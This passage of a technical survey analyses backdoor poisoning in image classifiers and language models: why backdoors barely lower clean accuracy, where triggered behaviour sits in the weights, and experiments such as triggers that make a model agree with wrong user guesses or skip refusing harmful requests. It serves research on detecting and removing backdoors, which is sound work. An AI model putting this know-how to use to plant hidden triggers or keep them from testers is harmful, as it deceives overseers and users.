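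The true increase in error is usually a little smaller, because f already gets some of the inputs that contain the trigger wrong. If f errs on 12% of them, the exact increase in the second case is 3% × (0.90 − 0.12) = 2.34 percentage points. The increase is smaller still when the trigger mostly occurs alongside the target label, which is why the 90% has to be a share of the inputs that contain the trigger, not of the whole test set.

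The same reasoning applies to a language model if we replace "the label is not the target" with "the hidden behaviour would be wrong here". The trigger "copper lantern" makes the geography model agree with the user's guess, which lowers accuracy only if the guess is wrong. If the phrase appeared in 1 of 10,000 questions and 40% of those included a wrong guess, the backdoor would lower accuracy by at most 0.004 percentage points.

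An ideal switch can't lower accuracy by more than the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. So if a backdoor has lowered a model's accuracy by two points, either at least 2% of the test inputs contain the trigger or the training changed the model's answers on inputs without it. To allow for such changes, the bound for a real network needs a second term, the share of trigger-free inputs on which the network's answer differs from that of f. This term would include both forgetting and false activations.

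### Room for a second behaviour

That extra term can be small only if the network has spare capacity for the switch. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) make this condition precise for two-label classifiers. They define a model type's "memorization capacity" as the number of separate sets of inputs it can label arbitrarily while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. They prove that a backdoor of the kind they define exists if this capacity, measured on sets of triggered inputs, is at least one, and doesn't exist if it is zero.

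Linear classifiers can show both cases. If the inputs have d dimensions but the ordinary data occupy only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. For example, if 50 border pixels are always black in a set of 784-pixel images, the capacity is at least 50, because a classifier can attach any weight to those pixels without changing its output on ordinary images. But if the ordinary data fill a solid region on both sides of the dividing plane, the capacity is zero, because any other plane would put some ordinary inputs on the wrong side.

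A classifier can have room for a backdoor even when the data leave no dimensions unused. Manoj and Blum also consider points spread evenly along a line, with a classifier that may switch labels more often than the true pattern requires. Its capacity can be above zero even though the data cover the whole line, because it can give wrong labels to isolated points that an ordinary input has no chance of hitting exactly.

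A text dataset contains only a small fraction of the possible word combinations. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but ten thousand questions of 20 words each contain at most 190,000 pairs of neighbouring words, less than 0.01% of those possible. A large network that can recognise even a few of the pairs absent from the questions can use one as a trigger.

Manoj and Blum assume that some classifier of the chosen type labels all the ordinary data correctly, that the trigger doesn't change an input's true label, and that the learner finds a classifier with the fewest training errors. They also require the backdoored classifier to fit every clean and triggered training example. A capacity of zero therefore rules out a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged, but not one that lowers it slightly.

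### When triggered and ordinary data overlap

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyse the cases in between. In their model, each training example is triggered with probability ρ. The attacker shifts a triggered example's input by a fixed vector, the trigger, and sets its label to 0. The learner sees only the mixture of clean and triggered examples and estimates the probability that an input has label 1. Wang and colleagues measure clean risk, the average gap between this estimate and the true probability on clean inputs.

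Clean risk can rise without any change in clean error. Suppose the training data in one small region of the input space contain 80 clean examples with label 1 and 20 triggered examples with label 0. The triggered examples lower the best estimate there from 1 to 0.8, which raises the clean risk, but the classifier still predicts 1. The prediction changes only when the triggered examples in the region outnumber the clean ones.

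This blending is the only way in which the triggered data change the ideal answer on clean inputs. Where no triggered data lie, the best predictor for the mixture is also the best predictor for clean data. The upper bound follows from this:

clean risk ≤ R/(1 − ρ) + C × [tail/(1 − ρ)]^α

R is the model's risk on its training mixture, and ρ is the poison rate. Clean examples make up a share 1 − ρ of that mixture, so the risk on them can't exceed R/(1 − ρ). The factor 1/(1 − ρ) is about 1.01 at a poison rate of 1%, 1.25 at 20% and 2 at 50%. C and α are constants that depend on how one measures the gap.

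The "tail" is the share of clean data that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of their class, measured along the trigger's direction. It limits how much the clean and triggered data can overlap. If the clean data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, the tail is 32% for a trigger of length 4, 4.6% for length 8 and 0.3% for length 12. So the further the triggered data lie from the clean data, the less they can disturb the clean predictions. The bound also requires the trigger to be at least four times as long as the gap between the two class centres along the trigger's direction.

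The lower bound shows when a cost is unavoidable:

clean risk ≥ C1 × (ρ × g)^β − C2 × R^(α/β)

The constant g is the lowest density of clean label-1 data in a small region one trigger-length from the centre of that data, and β is another constant set by the measure of risk. R normally shrinks towards zero with more training data, but the first term does not. If ordinary inputs often look like triggered ones, more data can't remove the conflict, and the floor rises with the poison rate. Wang and colleagues don't give values for C1 and C2, so the formula gives the direction of each factor's effect but can't predict how many points accuracy will drop.

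When data follow a bell-shaped distribution that spreads in every direction, a trigger of fixed length always leaves some overlap between clean and triggered inputs. A clean model keeps improving as its data grow, but the backdoored model eventually stops. The same trigger therefore does more relative harm to a better-trained model, even though the absolute harm may be tiny.

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated two-dimensional data. The two classes were normally distributed, with centres 6 units apart and variances of 3 along the line between the centres and 0.5 across it. The best possible classifier gets about 4% of such inputs wrong. They trained each model on 100 examples with a poison rate of 20%, using triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles to the line between the centres. They tested each model on 1,000 inputs and repeated the experiment 20 times.

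Longer triggers led to fewer errors on clean inputs, as the theory predicts. Clean error changed fairly little overall even though a fifth of the data carried the trigger, which is also encouraging for the theory. The error was highest when the trigger pointed from the label-0 cloud towards the label-1 cloud. That direction moves label-0 examples towards clean label-1 inputs while keeping their label at 0, which creates the overlap that the lower bound describes. But the learner was a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging the labels of nearby training examples and has no shared weights to overwrite. The simulation therefore tests the effect of overlap but provides little evidence about forgetting in a network.

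### When clean data leave a direction unused

The tail vanishes if every clean input has the same value in some direction, as with border pixels that are always black. A trigger of any size in that direction never overlaps with clean data. Wang and colleagues show that the clean risk is then at most R/(1 − ρ), and they prove a similar result for models that generate outputs instead of choosing a label.

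The theorem also assumes that the learner's risk falls as quickly on the mixture as it would on clean data alone, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. The theorem shows that the data create no conflict between the two behaviours, but not that a particular network will learn both equally well. Its standard for a successful backdoor also allows the risk to be any fixed multiple of the clean model's. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) points out that this multiple could be very large.

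Peinemann and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear models trained with a single poisoned example. If clean data have zero mean and zero variance in the direction of that example, the best poisoned model and the best clean model give identical outputs on every clean input. The proof splits the weights into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it. The first part doesn't affect clean inputs, which are zero along that direction, and the second doesn't affect the poisoned example, which lies entirely along it. The penalty on large weights splits in the same way, by Pythagoras' theorem, so training fits the two parts independently.

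To check this, they added a dimension to the data, set it to zero in every clean example and compared the two models on 100 test inputs. The predictions were identical to two decimal places.

If clean data use the direction, exact equality no longer holds. For this case, Peinemann and colleagues adapt the upper bound of Wang and colleagues and show that the clean risk is at most R/(1 − 1/n) for n training examples. This is 1.001 times R for 1,000 examples and 1.00002 times R for 50,000. The bound has no tail term because a single point has zero probability in continuous data. For a small number k of poisoned examples, the bound becomes R/(1 − k/n).

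These factors are less reassuring than they look because R is the risk of the poisoned model. If one extreme example distorts the whole fit, R rises and so does the bound. The bound also applies to training examples drawn at random from a mixture with a poison rate of 1/n, so a large dataset has about a 37% chance of containing no poisoned examples. In the paper's own tests, clean performance dropped modestly in some cases.

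### Triggered examples with ordinary content

The exact result depends on the poisoned example containing only the trigger. Most triggered examples also have ordinary content. For example, when "copper lantern" comes before a normal question about Kenya, the question activates much of what the model uses to answer it without the phrase. Two theory papers from 2026 analyze such examples, both for data made of two classes with bell-shaped distributions.

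Flynn and colleagues study linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. The attacker takes examples from one class, adds a trigger and gives them the other class's label. If the trigger is very weak, these are just mislabelled examples, and they pull the weights away from the direction that separates the clean classes. As the trigger gets stronger, the model can fit the poisoned examples through the trigger alone. The weights then align better with the clean direction, and with unlimited data they approach the weights that the clean data alone would produce. For a squared-error loss and a poison rate of 5%, the paper's formula implies that this alignment is between 5% and 10% lower with the weakest trigger than with a very strong one.

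Lower alignment doesn't always mean lower accuracy. In this model:

clean accuracy = Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀCθ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ points from the midpoint between the classes to the centre of one of them, and C describes the spread of the data. The numerator is the alignment. If training makes all the weights 10% smaller, the numerator and denominator shrink in the same proportion, so no answer changes. With unlimited data, this is roughly what happens for strong triggers.

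With limited data, some of the spread in the denominator comes from random errors in the estimated weights, and this noise doesn't shrink in proportion to the alignment. It grows with the number of input dimensions per training example. Flynn and colleagues estimate that it made up about 20% of the squared denominator for a classifier of aeroplanes and cars, with 3,072 dimensions and about 9,600 training images. Suppose such a classifier is 90% accurate and its alignment falls by 10% while the noise stays the same. The value inside Φ then falls by 2.3%, and accuracy drops to about 89.5%. So a backdoor can slightly lower clean accuracy in a model with little training data, an effect that would disappear with plenty of data.

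In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) add a squared term to the linear classifier, which lets it respond to a large value in a chosen direction. They prove that overall clean accuracy changes only in proportion to the square of the poison rate, so halving a low poison rate cuts the change to about a quarter. This holds with or without the squared term and for any fixed trigger strength. The proof assumes bell-shaped noise, a fixed direction for the squared term and a squared-error loss minimised over unlimited data.

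The change is this small because the source class loses about as much accuracy as the target class gains. Relabelling some source-class examples as the target class moves the decision boundary slightly into the source class's region. For a problem on which the clean classifier is right 93% of the time, relabelling 5% of the source class (2.5% of all the data) lowers accuracy on that class by about 1.4 points and raises it on the target class by about as much. Average accuracy barely changes, but only because the two classes are equally common. In a test set with nine source-class inputs for every target-class input, the same shift would lower accuracy by about 1.1 points.

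Seddik and Seddik also trained their models on 10,000 points drawn from bell-shaped distributions, some of them fitted to image collections. On purely synthetic data with 1%, 2% or 5% of the source class poisoned, clean accuracy was 0.93 in every case but one, where it was 0.92. On data fitted to two kinds of handwritten digit, it stayed at 0.97 with the squared term and 0.85 without it. Rounding to two decimal places could hide a change of a few tenths of a percentage point. The theory also predicts nearly the same clean accuracy for both models, which doesn't match the gap between 0.97 and 0.85, so the digit results support the theory less than their constant accuracy suggests.

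### Where the argument fails

The argument fails most directly when the trigger is common. If the geography model's trigger were the word "capital", nearly every test question would contain it. Even an ideal switch would then fail on most questions with a wrong guess. The mixed data would also contain contradictory answers to almost identical prompts, and more training data wouldn't solve either problem.

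Mixing in clean examples protects clean accuracy less when the poison rate is high. At a poison rate of 20%, one unit of extra clean loss is offset by a four-unit reduction in loss on triggered examples, and the limit on extra clean error rises from about 1 point to 25. At 50%, the limit is 100 points and no longer constrains the error. If the attacker replaces clean examples instead of adding new ones, the model also has less clean data to learn from.

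A poison rate that is low overall can be high within one topic. Suppose triggered examples make up 1% of the geography data, but all of them are about Kenya, and half of the Kenya questions contain the trigger phrase. If the model learns to agree with guesses about Kenya whether or not the phrase is present, its clean accuracy on Kenya questions could fall sharply while its overall clean accuracy barely changes.

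At low poison rates, too little capacity may harm the backdoor more than it harms clean accuracy. If we remove v from the model with two weights, it can't detect the trigger, and the best value of w on the mixture is 1 − 2ρ. At a poison rate of 1% this is 0.98, so the clean answer is still right and the backdoor fails. The clean answer becomes wrong only once more than half the data are poisoned. A model with slightly more capacity might fit the triggered inputs at the expense of a small group of clean inputs that resemble them.

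A network may also learn a broader trigger than the attacker intended. "Copper lantern" might occur in one question out of a million, but a model that reacted to "copper" alone would misbehave far more often, because questions about Zambia and Chile mention copper mining. If 1 in 500 questions contained the word and 40% of those included a wrong guess, accuracy could fall by up to 0.08 percentage points, which is less than one mistake in a 500-question test.

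## Where in the weights the triggered behaviour sits

A network with a backdoor can keep its clean accuracy in two ways. The hidden behaviour may use weights that ordinary answers don't depend on, or it may use the same weights, with changes whose effects cancel out on clean inputs. Clean accuracy looks the same in both cases, but removing weights or restoring their old values reveals the difference.

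### Cancelling out in a single unit

A linear unit's output is w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs. If training changes the weights by δ, the output becomes w·x + δ·x. Clean outputs stay the same if δ·x = 0 for every clean x. The output for a triggered input x + t then changes by δ·t, which can be large. Such a change is called orthogonal because δ is at right angles to every clean input, but not to the trigger.

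Suppose the unit adds two sensor readings that always agree on clean inputs. It starts with a weight of 1 on each reading and a weight of 0 on a third input, which is always zero on clean data. One backdoor is triggered by the third input and changes only that input's weight, to −6. Another is triggered by a mismatch between the two readings and changes their weights to 7 and −5. The table gives the output when both readings are 2, with and without a trigger of size 1.

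| Backdoor and edit | Weights | Clean output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weight, as trained | 1, 1, −6 | 4 | −2 |
| Third weight set to 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared weights, as trained | 7, −5, 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Second weight set to 0 | 7, 0, 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Second weight restored to 1 | 7, 1, 0 | 16 | 17 |
| Both weights restored to 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 5 |

Both backdoors are perfectly orthogonal, with δ·t = −6, and rely on a direction that clean data leave unused, which is why clean accuracy survives. Only the first has a weight of its own, so orthogonality doesn't show that a backdoor sits in separate weights.

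If the backdoor and the clean task use separate weights, some edit should remove the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. If they share weights, removing or restoring only some of those weights should damage clean answers too. Restoring every changed weight to its original value removes the backdoor in both cases, so it doesn't show which is true. An edit that leaves the backdoor working doesn't show this either, because the network may be able to produce the same behaviour in several ways.

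In a deep network, the same condition holds approximately for small changes, with the gradient of the output with respect to the weights replacing x. On clean inputs, δ must be nearly orthogonal to this gradient.

### An unusual task doesn't need unusual weights

A backdoor very unlike the ordinary task might need its own weights. In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how unlike the two tasks are. They treat each task as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. They define the distance between two tasks as the largest difference between the averages of any one function, with values from 0 to 1, over the two distributions. The distance is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for tasks with nothing in common.

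One comparison on CIFAR-10 covered five existing attacks, each of which made the network mistake one class for another. With one triggered example for every ten in the source class, four were about as far from the ordinary task as that amount of poison allows. The fifth, which trains the network to give triggered and clean images similar internal features, reached about two thirds of that distance. It succeeded on only 83% of triggered images, compared with nearly 100% for a simple patch.

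These distances describe the data, and a trigger that is far from ordinary data can still require little change to the weights. The composite attack, which uses a blend of two ordinary images as its trigger, is an example. Tang and colleagues estimate that such blends are about 60 million times less probable in ordinary data than the original images, compared with about 400 times for the patch. The estimate depends on a generative model of the images and is surely rough. But the network already recognises each half of the blend, so learning the trigger requires little change to the weights.

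### Gradient angles and pruning

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fed a network a batch of 1,024 clean images and a batch of triggered ones. They averaged the gradient with respect to the weights over each batch and measured the angle between the two averages. If the angle is 90°, a small training step on either the clean task or the backdoor task has almost no effect on the other.

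After 100 passes through CIFAR-10, the angle was 79° for a simple patch and between 71° and 75° for three other patch-like triggers. It was 43° for the composite attack, almost the same as the 42° reported for a model with no backdoor. This fits the idea that a trigger made of ordinary features uses the same weights the model uses for clean inputs.

Zhang and colleagues follow earlier work in counting an angle of about 70° as orthogonal, which is a loose standard. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, while two random directions among this network's roughly 11 million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. Even the patch triggers therefore overlap considerably with the ordinary task in weight space.

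A smaller angle also didn't mean lower clean accuracy. The composite model scored 92.5% on clean images, compared with 93.8% for the clean model, but an attack with an angle of 71° had the lowest score, 90.5%. Attacks using the same patch provide better evidence. Training the patch to affect only one class reduced the angle from 79° to between 47° and 50°, yet clean accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 93.9%, probably because training included clean examples throughout.

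The paper's main theorem shows that if later clean learning moves the weights at right angles to the backdoor's gradient, the triggered outputs don't change. This helps explain why a backdoor survives clean training, but not why the model keeps its clean accuracy when the backdoor is added.

Pruning, which removes whole units from the network, is a more direct test of whether the backdoor sits in separate weights. One standard method, fine-pruning, removes units that are mostly inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. On the patch model, it cut attack success from 100% to 1.5% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.2%. The same treatment lowered the clean model's accuracy by 2.0 points, so removing the backdoor accounted for only about 0.3 points of the patch model's drop. On the composite model, attack success fell only from 94.4% to 91.3%.

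The triggered behaviour seems to sit in separate weights in the first case and shared weights in the second, though the fine-tuning step may partly explain the first result. Zhang and colleagues argue that pruning works best against highly orthogonal backdoors, but their CIFAR-10 results support this only weakly. Fine-pruning brought attack success below 6% for five of the seven attacks with angles above 70°, and for four of the six with smaller angles.

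### Directions are not separate weights

Triggered inputs are often distinct from clean ones in a network's internal features, which can look like evidence that separate weights handle them. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) finds the direction of this difference by averaging a layer's features over triggered inputs, subtracting the average over clean ones, and scaling the result to length 1. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that such a direction is easy to find for anyone who knows the trigger.

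However, a direction is a pattern across many units, and the weights that process it can also process other patterns. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) makes the related point that models with similar features can rely on different internal mechanisms. The separation isn't universal either. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed as counterexamples.

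### The backdoor as a difference between two models

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, once with a backdoor and once without. They subtracted the clean weights from the backdoored ones to get a "backdoor vector", which is the δ of the linear unit on a much larger scale. They then added multiples of this vector to the clean model.

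As the multiple grew, attack success rose sharply and clean accuracy stayed stable. This is good evidence of orthogonality, since a larger multiple would also magnify any harm to clean outputs. However, accuracy can stay the same even when those outputs change slightly.

Another test averaged one model containing a simple patch backdoor with nine clean models. This shrank the backdoor vector to about a tenth of its size, which was too small for the trigger to work. Attack success on CIFAR-100 was 0.2%, and clean accuracy was 89.7%, the same as for an average of clean models alone.

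The vector, which is the difference in weights between a backdoored and a clean fine-tuning run, wasn't confined to a few weights. Its sparsity was about 0.33 on a scale from 0 (spread evenly) to 1 (a single weight), almost the same as for the change produced by ordinary fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence against the backdoor having its own small set of weights, because the vector also includes the many differences between two fine-tuning runs that have nothing to do with the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues tested only image classification, so it is unknown whether the same is true of language models.

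### Language models that reuse their own machinery

Gaperon is a family of French and English language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training, the initial stage of training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the triggers use the parts of the model that normally control its output language.

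They studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They ran each model on English passages followed by a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. They then did the same without a trigger, comparing passages in the target language with passages in English. This gave them the top ten "trigger heads" and the top ten "language heads" for each language.

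Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two lists shared between three and six heads out of ten. In the 8-billion model, they shared five for French and six for German. Since that model has 1,024 heads, two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

The overlap shows that both behaviours use these heads, but not that they need them. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by disabling the shared heads. The models became worse at predicting German text both with and without the trigger, as expected if both behaviours depend on these heads. For French, the two larger models showed no significant change in either case. The researchers suggest that this is because French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it. The test therefore clearly supports sharing only for German.

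*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the 8-billion model, traced the French trigger from input to output. Many heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the text, and no single head contributed more than about 3% of the effect. Through much of the middle of the network, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English still classified the text as English, even though the signal was present and necessary. The final layer then turned the signal into French, and one block of weights, which ordinary French also passes through, accounted for about 62% of the effect.

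The trigger therefore seems to have its own direction in the middle layers and to use shared weights at the end of the network. The separate direction is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because the ordinary French direction is poorly defined in those middle layers. Corrupting the signal at the last position at any layer stopped the trigger, but it could also make the model produce nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened, so the effect on clean performance is unknown.

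Other language-model backdoors may be more concentrated. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single attention head in a key layer cut attack success by 38% to 60%. These heads could also matter for the model's answers to clean inputs.

### Restoring and removing weights in Khilar's models

The Gaperon triggers date from pre-training, so they may not be typical of backdoors added by fine-tuning. Khilar's capital-city models acquired theirs through fine-tuning, in which 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger phrase. Other examples paired honest answers with decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's words.

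Khilar compared each model's weights with those of a trusted clean model to find which token the difference acted on most strongly in the early layers, allowing for the differences normally found between clean models. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors counted in the main test. However, the backdoor does not seem to sit in those weights, because attack success was still 0.97 after Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value before fine-tuning.

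The scan found a trace left by learning the trigger, not the mechanism that makes the trigger work. It still ranked the trigger first in one model whose backdoor no longer worked at all.

Restoring progressively more of the early layers stopped the backdoor in three models, after 7, 9 and 15 layers. No single block of four layers was necessary. The behaviour seems to have several overlapping routes through the early layers, so restoring only a few leaves enough routes intact. These resets help locate the backdoor, but without clean accuracy measurements after each one, they can't show whether ordinary answers use the same layers.

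In a second set of edits, Khilar removed the direction of a single token from the weights in layers 0 to 5 of 17 models. When the scan chose the token automatically, this cut average attack success from 1.00 to 0.14 and clean accuracy from 0.87 to 0.82. In 14 of the 17 models, the edit met Khilar's standard for success, which allowed only small losses in ordinary performance. In those models, at least, the response to the trigger was largely separable from ordinary behaviour.

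The result depended heavily on which token's direction was removed. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", removing the direction of "protocol" worked well. Removing the direction of "Zen", also part of the trigger, left the trigger working and damaged clean accuracy, because that direction overlaps with those of ordinary tokens. In one of the five models with this trigger, the scan wrongly selected "capital", a word central to the ordinary questions. The published averages imply that clean accuracy in that model fell to about 0.03 while the trigger still worked every time.

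Khilar also tried subtracting the weight change that makes a model agree with users in general. Attack success fell to 0.03, but clean accuracy also fell, from 0.87 to 0.67. Recognising the trigger phrase may use few of the weights that ordinary questions rely on, but agreeing with the user uses weights the model also needs to answer correctly.

### Which view fits which models

In language models, the evidence suggests that triggered and normal behaviour share weights, though the trigger has a partly separate signal. The evidence is strongest for Gaperon's German trigger, where disabling the same attention heads harmed both behaviours. Results from Khilar's fine-tuned models also suggest shared weights, but these models have at most about half a billion parameters and perform one artificial task. None of these studies includes a comparable test on a large model with a backdoor added by fine-tuning.

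In image classifiers, the location of the backdoor depends more on the trigger. A small patch can rely on units that the network can lose with little effect on clean accuracy, which is close to the view that the backdoor is separate from the clean task. A trigger built from ordinary image content behaves much more as though it shares units with the clean task. In the CLIP results, the backdoor's weight change barely affects clean answers, which is consistent with both views.

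A tester therefore can't assume that a backdoor would be easy to cut out if clean accuracy is good, or that inserting it lowered clean accuracy if an attempt to cut it out fails.

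## What experiments have found about clean performance in backdoored models

In most published experiments, a backdoor changed a model's clean accuracy by no more than two or three percentage points, and sometimes the backdoored model scored higher. These results are not equally good evidence, because researchers chose different models for comparison and some of their backdoors hardly worked when they tested clean performance. A few experiments found clear losses, mostly under conditions where theory predicts them.

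### Digits and traffic signs in 2017

Gu and colleagues made the first comparisons with a small image network that reads MNIST digits. In one test, a mark in the corner of the image made the network answer with the next digit up. The backdoored network got 0.48% of clean images wrong, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data, a difference of about two images in a test set of 10,000. When the mark was present, the backdoored network gave the next digit up for 99.4% of images. They also trained 90 networks, each backdoored to read one particular digit as another. The error rates of these networks on clean images ranged from 0.05 percentage points below the clean network's to 0.17 points above it.

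This was an easy case because the trigger changed the images along a direction in which clean images do not vary. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner was dark in every clean image.

A second test used a network that finds and classifies US road signs in photographs. Three backdoored versions were each trained with a different sticker as the trigger. On photographs without these stickers, they scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. They classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

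Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs changed more than these averages, falling from 88.3% to 82.9%, 76.3% and 84.7% in the three networks, while accuracy on warning signs rose slightly in all three. A fourth version, which gave a random wrong answer when the sticker was present, had an accuracy of 83.2% on speed-limit signs and 86.4% overall. The linear theory of Seddik and Seddik predicts the opposite for the first three networks, because the class that the attacker's label favours should gain accuracy.

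All four backdoored networks lost accuracy on speed-limit signs, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Gu and colleagues compared all four with the same clean network. If that network was unusually good at speed-limit signs, every backdoored version would look worse. The paper also gives the clean network's accuracy on stop signs as 89.7% in one table and 87.8% in another, so a difference of a point or two means little here.

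The fourth network also shows why attack success should be compared with a clean network's performance on the same stickered signs. The fourth network classified only 1.3% of them correctly, but the stickers also lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because a sticker hides part of the sign.

### The retrained traffic-sign network

Gu and colleagues then imagined a user who downloads the US network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user retrains only the last layers, using exclusively clean Swedish images. They compared the resulting network with a clean US network adapted in the same way.

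The Swedish network with the backdoored ancestor scored 74.9% on clean signs, and the reference network scored 72.7%. With the trigger present, the backdoored network's score fell 13.3 points to 61.6%, while the reference network's fell only 2.5 points to 70.2%.

The backdoored network's higher clean score is probably due to chance variation in training. The network scored 13.7 points higher than the reference on mandatory signs and 4.6 points lower on warning signs, and a backdoor for US stop signs doesn't obviously explain either difference. Differences this large between two networks also weaken the evidence that the backdoor caused the 12-point loss on US speed-limit signs.

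Clean accuracy fell when Gu and colleagues amplified the network's response to the trigger. They had expected this to strengthen the attack with little effect on clean signs. At an amplification of 20, clean accuracy was 68.3%, 4.4 points below the reference, and accuracy with the trigger was 45.1%. At 100, clean accuracy was 59.4% and accuracy with the trigger was 30.8%.

Amplifying the units that had seemed to respond only to the trigger changed the clean score, so they must also have responded a little to ordinary Swedish signs. The backdoor's weight change was therefore only roughly orthogonal to clean inputs, and amplification enlarged the resulting error.

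### Digit tasks learned in sequence

The clearest link between backdoors and forgetting comes from *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* by Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020). They trained networks with EWC on five tasks in turn. In the "split" version of MNIST, each task was to distinguish two digits, beginning with 0 and 1. They kept the first task's training data clean and poisoned 1% of the data in all four later tasks, in the last two, or in only the last one.

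On clean test images, the three poisoned networks averaged 99.2%, 99.2% and 98.8% accuracy over the five tasks, compared with 99.1% for a network trained on the same sequence without poison. The largest loss on a single task was in the network with poison only in the last task, whose accuracy on the first task was 96.4% instead of 98.1%.

Umer and colleagues then put the trigger into a growing share of the first task's test images. For the network with four poisoned tasks, accuracy on that task fell as follows:

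| Share of test images with the trigger | Accuracy on the first task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 94.7% |
| 25% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 76.1% |

The network still recognised trigger-free images just as well, although the paper describes the drop in accuracy as forgetting. Accuracy falls because each successive test contains more images that trigger the backdoor. If accuracy on clean images stays at 98.6%, the table implies that the network classified between 54% and 59% of triggered images correctly. The task has only two answers, so a network that gave the same answer to every triggered image would get about half right. The table therefore mixes clean accuracy with the effect of the attack, and a tester should report them separately.

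The same paper found a small but more consistent drop in clean accuracy on shuffled digits, the benchmark Kirkpatrick and colleagues used to test EWC. Average clean accuracy was 97.1% without poison and between 96.5% and 96.6% with it. Clean accuracy fell most on the last task, by about 1.5 points, and rose slightly on the first.

Forgetting would normally harm the oldest task most, so it doesn't explain this pattern. The network may instead have run short of capacity, with EWC's penalties leaving it too little freedom to learn both the trigger and the last shuffle well. That is a guess, because the paper doesn't investigate the cause. It also gives a single score for each condition, with no spread across repeated runs.

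### Language models fine-tuned to refuse

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors in much larger models. In their main fine-tuning experiment, they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger phrase. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and plotted the median of five runs for each setting.

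They measured clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. For the geography model, a tester who knew the phrase "Copper lantern" might try "Copper ladder". If the model has learned to react to "copper" alone, ordinary questions will rarely reveal this, but near-trigger accuracy will be low.

Both measures stayed high at every dataset size. However, "clean accuracy" in this experiment meant the share of harmful requests without the trigger that the model refused, so it measured how reliably the hidden behaviour stayed off. In the terms used for the geography model, it is closer to 100% minus the false activation rate (the share of clean inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears anyway). A model could score 100% and still have become much worse at answering questions.

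Souly and colleagues therefore also ran standard tests on one randomly chosen model, which had 100 poisoned examples among its 1,000 fine-tuning examples. This model had a clean accuracy of 100%, a near-trigger accuracy of 93% and an attack success rate of 96%. They compared it with the original Llama model and with a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without any poison, asking 100 questions from each test:

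| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that sound harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The backdoored model scored 20 points lower on ARC-Easy than the original model but 25 points higher than the other fine-tuned model, so most of the damage came from the fine-tuning itself. Some of the drop came from the answer format rather than lost knowledge, because the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions and both fine-tuned models had trouble answering with a letter.

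Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model did better because its dataset was more varied. In their experiments, the number of refusal examples always equalled the number of poisoned ones, so a dataset with no poison apparently had no refusals either. The two fine-tuned models therefore differ in more than the backdoor, and comparing them doesn't show that the backdoor caused the improvement. With only 100 questions, the rise in refusals on XSTest from 29% to 39% could also be due to chance.

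### Near-trigger accuracy can fall on its own

Souly and colleagues also continued pre-training Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate states. The trigger made the model switch from English to German, and they measured clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free texts in which it didn't switch.

Poisoning didn't change clean accuracy at any of the three pre-training stages tested, but accuracy on text similar to the trigger phrase fell somewhat because the model had learned a broader trigger than intended. Ordinary text seldom contains anything close to the phrase, so the clean test didn't detect this. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly during further clean training.

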